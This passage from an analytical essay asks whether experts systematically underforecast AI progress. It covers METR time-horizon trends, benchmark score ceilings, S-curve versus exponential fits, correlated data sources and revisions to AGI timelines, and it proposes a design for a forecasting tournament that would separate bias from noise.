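METR published its seven-month trend in March 2025. The horizon of o3, which OpenAI released that April, was 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 2 hours 13 minutes by the release of GPT-5 in August, and doubling every four months would have given 2 hours 55 minutes. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The older, seven-month rate was closer, but this short test again depends on two individual models.

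Other extrapolations from that spring missed in both directions. The AI 2027 scenario included a curve with accelerating growth, which tdko read as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the record was still 1.5 hours. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and by October 2026 he judged them too slow. An expert who had followed his trend exactly would have forecast too low, even without damping the trend.

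Ho and colleagues also asked how a trend forecast from September 2024 would have done. A straight line fitted only to the models available by then slightly underestimated capability over the next year. They attribute the shortfall to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Because they deliberately chose a date just before those models appeared, the result shows how a trend forecast performs when it misses a breakthrough. They also reconstructed the forecast in 2025, so it is weaker evidence than one published at the time.

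As with solar costs, only the difference between the expert's forecast and the trend forecast can count as damping, and few of the AI studies recorded a trend forecast for every question.

### Score ceilings and the choice of benchmarks

On a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, progress has to slow down eventually even if capability keeps growing at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues model a score as

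score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score responds. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Suppose α × (C − D) starts at −2 and rises by 1 every year, and a forecaster always expects last year's gain to repeat.

| Year | Score | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | | |
| 1 | 27% | | |
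| 2 | 50% | 42% | +8 |
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 96% | −8 |
| 5 | 95% | 103% | −8 |

The same rule gives forecasts that are too low on a hard benchmark and too high on an easy one, and in year 5 it gives an impossible score. A study that collected only forecasts about difficult new benchmarks would find a bias towards low forecasts, while one that collected only forecasts about nearly solved benchmarks would find the opposite. Mistakes in a benchmark's official answers can make the overestimates worse. If 5% of those answers are wrong, even a perfect system will score only about 95%.

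Tournament organisers have good reason to prefer new benchmarks, because forecasts about solved ones would be pointless. So many of their questions cover the period when scores rise fastest. FrontierMath is an extreme case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's launch.

The same paper claims that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and lists forecasts that were too low. The list includes Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023, although his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and only slightly too low for MMLU. Together, these errors are about what an unbiased forecaster should make.

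Including every question avoids this kind of selective counting. Metaculus did this in an older review of its AI questions, responding to a claim that its forecasts were close to chance. It said the claim depended on a small subset of the questions, and found that across all of them its crowd clearly beat simple baselines. The review measured accuracy but did not measure bias.

Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that test designers favour tasks with clear answers because a computer can mark them. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extending METR's chart would suggest. METR agrees that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, although it has found similar exponential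 trends in other fields.

If Naam is right, an expert who thought mainly about real work may have been right about that work and still forecast benchmarks too low. The forecast would be wrong, because the question was about a benchmark. But raising it to correct the error and then using it to predict changes in the workplace would create a new error.

### The case that growth is levelling off

Experts who expected slower growth may have predicted a real slowdown too early. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. On their curve, growth stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025. They consider both this curve and exponential growth plausible.

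An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its maximum when growth stops speeding up. METR had measured horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. So the curve was probably near 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

The curve fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% error is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon and 0.2 minutes on a two-minute horizon. Squaring makes the larger error count 3,600 times as much, so the mean squared error depends almost entirely on the latest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also evaluated every curve on the data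 used to fit it, which does not test how well it predicts.

METR objects that early data cannot show where growth will stop, because small changes in the data can produce very different estimates.

Later results contradict the simple curve. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, and the 50% horizon must be longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. The same ratio would put Mythos's 50% horizon at around 17 hours, which fits the warning METR added the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new tasks raised some horizons, but even a 55% increase would raise the curve's ceiling only to about five hours.

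Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which these data test less directly:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term describes a language model's ability without special training in reasoning, and the reasoning term describes what that training adds. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their weights. On their estimates, growth in the base term stopped speeding up in November 2024, and growth in the reasoning term would do so in June 2026.

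This model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, so we can't tell from Mythos which is right, though it was probably well above both. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have reached only about nine hours by May, even on the new tasks. The projections diverge after July, but by then the leading systems may already be too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Testing the plateau would require longer tasks.

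Ge and colleagues' theoretical argument does not depend on the fitted dates. They prove that the product of several S-shaped curves can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as new curves take off while older ones flatten. Growth stops after the last curve flattens. On this view, a forecaster who extends the exponential trend is predicting another advance as large as reasoning, while one who damps the trend doubts that such an advance will arrive in time. Past scores can show how often such advances came, but Ge and colleagues say that predicting the next one requires knowledge of the field.

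### Changing benchmarks and dependent sources

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether public data can support forecasts of AI progress. He assembled records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he warns that his sample is not a complete list of systems.

METR's change of tasks illustrates Costa's main concern. He compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new sets. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones, a slope of 1.206 on logarithmic scales. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by that slope gives 137 days, close to METR's new estimate of 131. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the new tasks rather than from the AI systems.

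A forecaster can appear biased for the same reason. Suppose someone correctly predicted that horizons would grow by a factor of 4 on the old tasks. Horizons on the new tasks would then grow by a factor of about 5.3, so the forecast would look 25% too low. The size of this effect is uncertain, because with seven systems the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference reliably would take about 31 systems.

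The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he transformed the scores with the inverse of the S-shaped formula above, they rose at almost the same rate on both tests. On a simple logarithmic scale, they rose almost twice as fast on MMLU-Pro.

He also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his records, or 73%, came from METR. To measure this concentration, he squares each source's share, adds the squares to get 0.542, and takes the reciprocal, which is equivalent to having 1.85 equal sources. If METR's tasks favour recent models, all 52 measurements will exaggerate progress. When a forecaster is too low on ten questions that use METR's data, the ten errors are therefore not independent.

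### Revised dates for general AI

Revisions to forecasts of general AI offer a limited test for bias, even before the outcomes are known. A sound forecaster has no reason to expect the next revision to go in a particular direction, so repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest under-reaction to new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports such moves in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Language models drafted most of that paper, under human direction and checking.

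These revisions are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and all the forecasters saw it. Sarma and colleagues add that describing the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the revision itself. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates both earlier and later.

### What a decisive test would need

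Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge calibration, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. To separate bias from noise, the organisers would have to fix the questions, deadlines and scoring rules in advance and score every question at its deadline.

They would also need many more independent questions than the existing studies contain. Suppose 70% of outcomes land above a panel's medians, instead of the 50% expected from a sound panel. An 80% chance of detecting this bias takes about 47 independent questions. If the results within one field have a correlation of 0.2, then m questions are worth

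m / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.2)

independent ones. Twenty questions about coding would be worth about four, and even a thousand would be worth only about five. The test therefore needs at least ten fields that don't share the same surprises.

AI may not have ten fields that are independent enough for this test. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems now hold five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest. He works with a company that makes one of these systems. In 2025 he doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, but he changed his mind, partly because they had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. If the same advance improves AI at both mathematics and political forecasting, the two fields are not fully independent. Organisers could add other technologies and repeat the test for several years, so that each round brings new surprises.

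The questions should include trends that stop. To include them, organisers could choose every series that meets a rule on the starting date, such as three years of growth, and keep it whatever happens next. They would need to record each series' latest value, the date of that value and the benchmark version. If the benchmark changes, they would need to rerun some AI systems on both versions. Before the experts answer, organisers should also publish a no-change forecast and forecasts that extend the long-run and recent trends. With enough questions, the results would distinguish the main explanations.

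| Experts' forecasts | Outcomes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below both trends | Close to the recent trend | Too much damping |
| Below both trends | Close to the experts' forecasts | Justified damping |
| Close to the long-run trend | Close to the recent trend | Reliance on an old trend |
| Close to the recent trend | Above both trends | An acceleration that the trends missed |

An experiment could test reliance on old trends more directly by showing a random half of the experts a chart of the whole record and the other half a chart of only the past two years. If the second group's forecasts were close to the recent trend, the first group's shortfall would probably come from the choice of data. If the second group's forecasts were also well below that trend, damping would be the better explanation.

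The results for individual forecasters would also be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, although the median forecasts were low. If the same people were closest on many unrelated questions, they probably knew something the others didn't; otherwise, luck would be a better explanation.

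Some surveys already meet part of this standard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collects forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on research. But respondents choose which questions to answer, so those who expect fast progress on a benchmark may be more likely to forecast it. Assigning the questions at random would prevent that.
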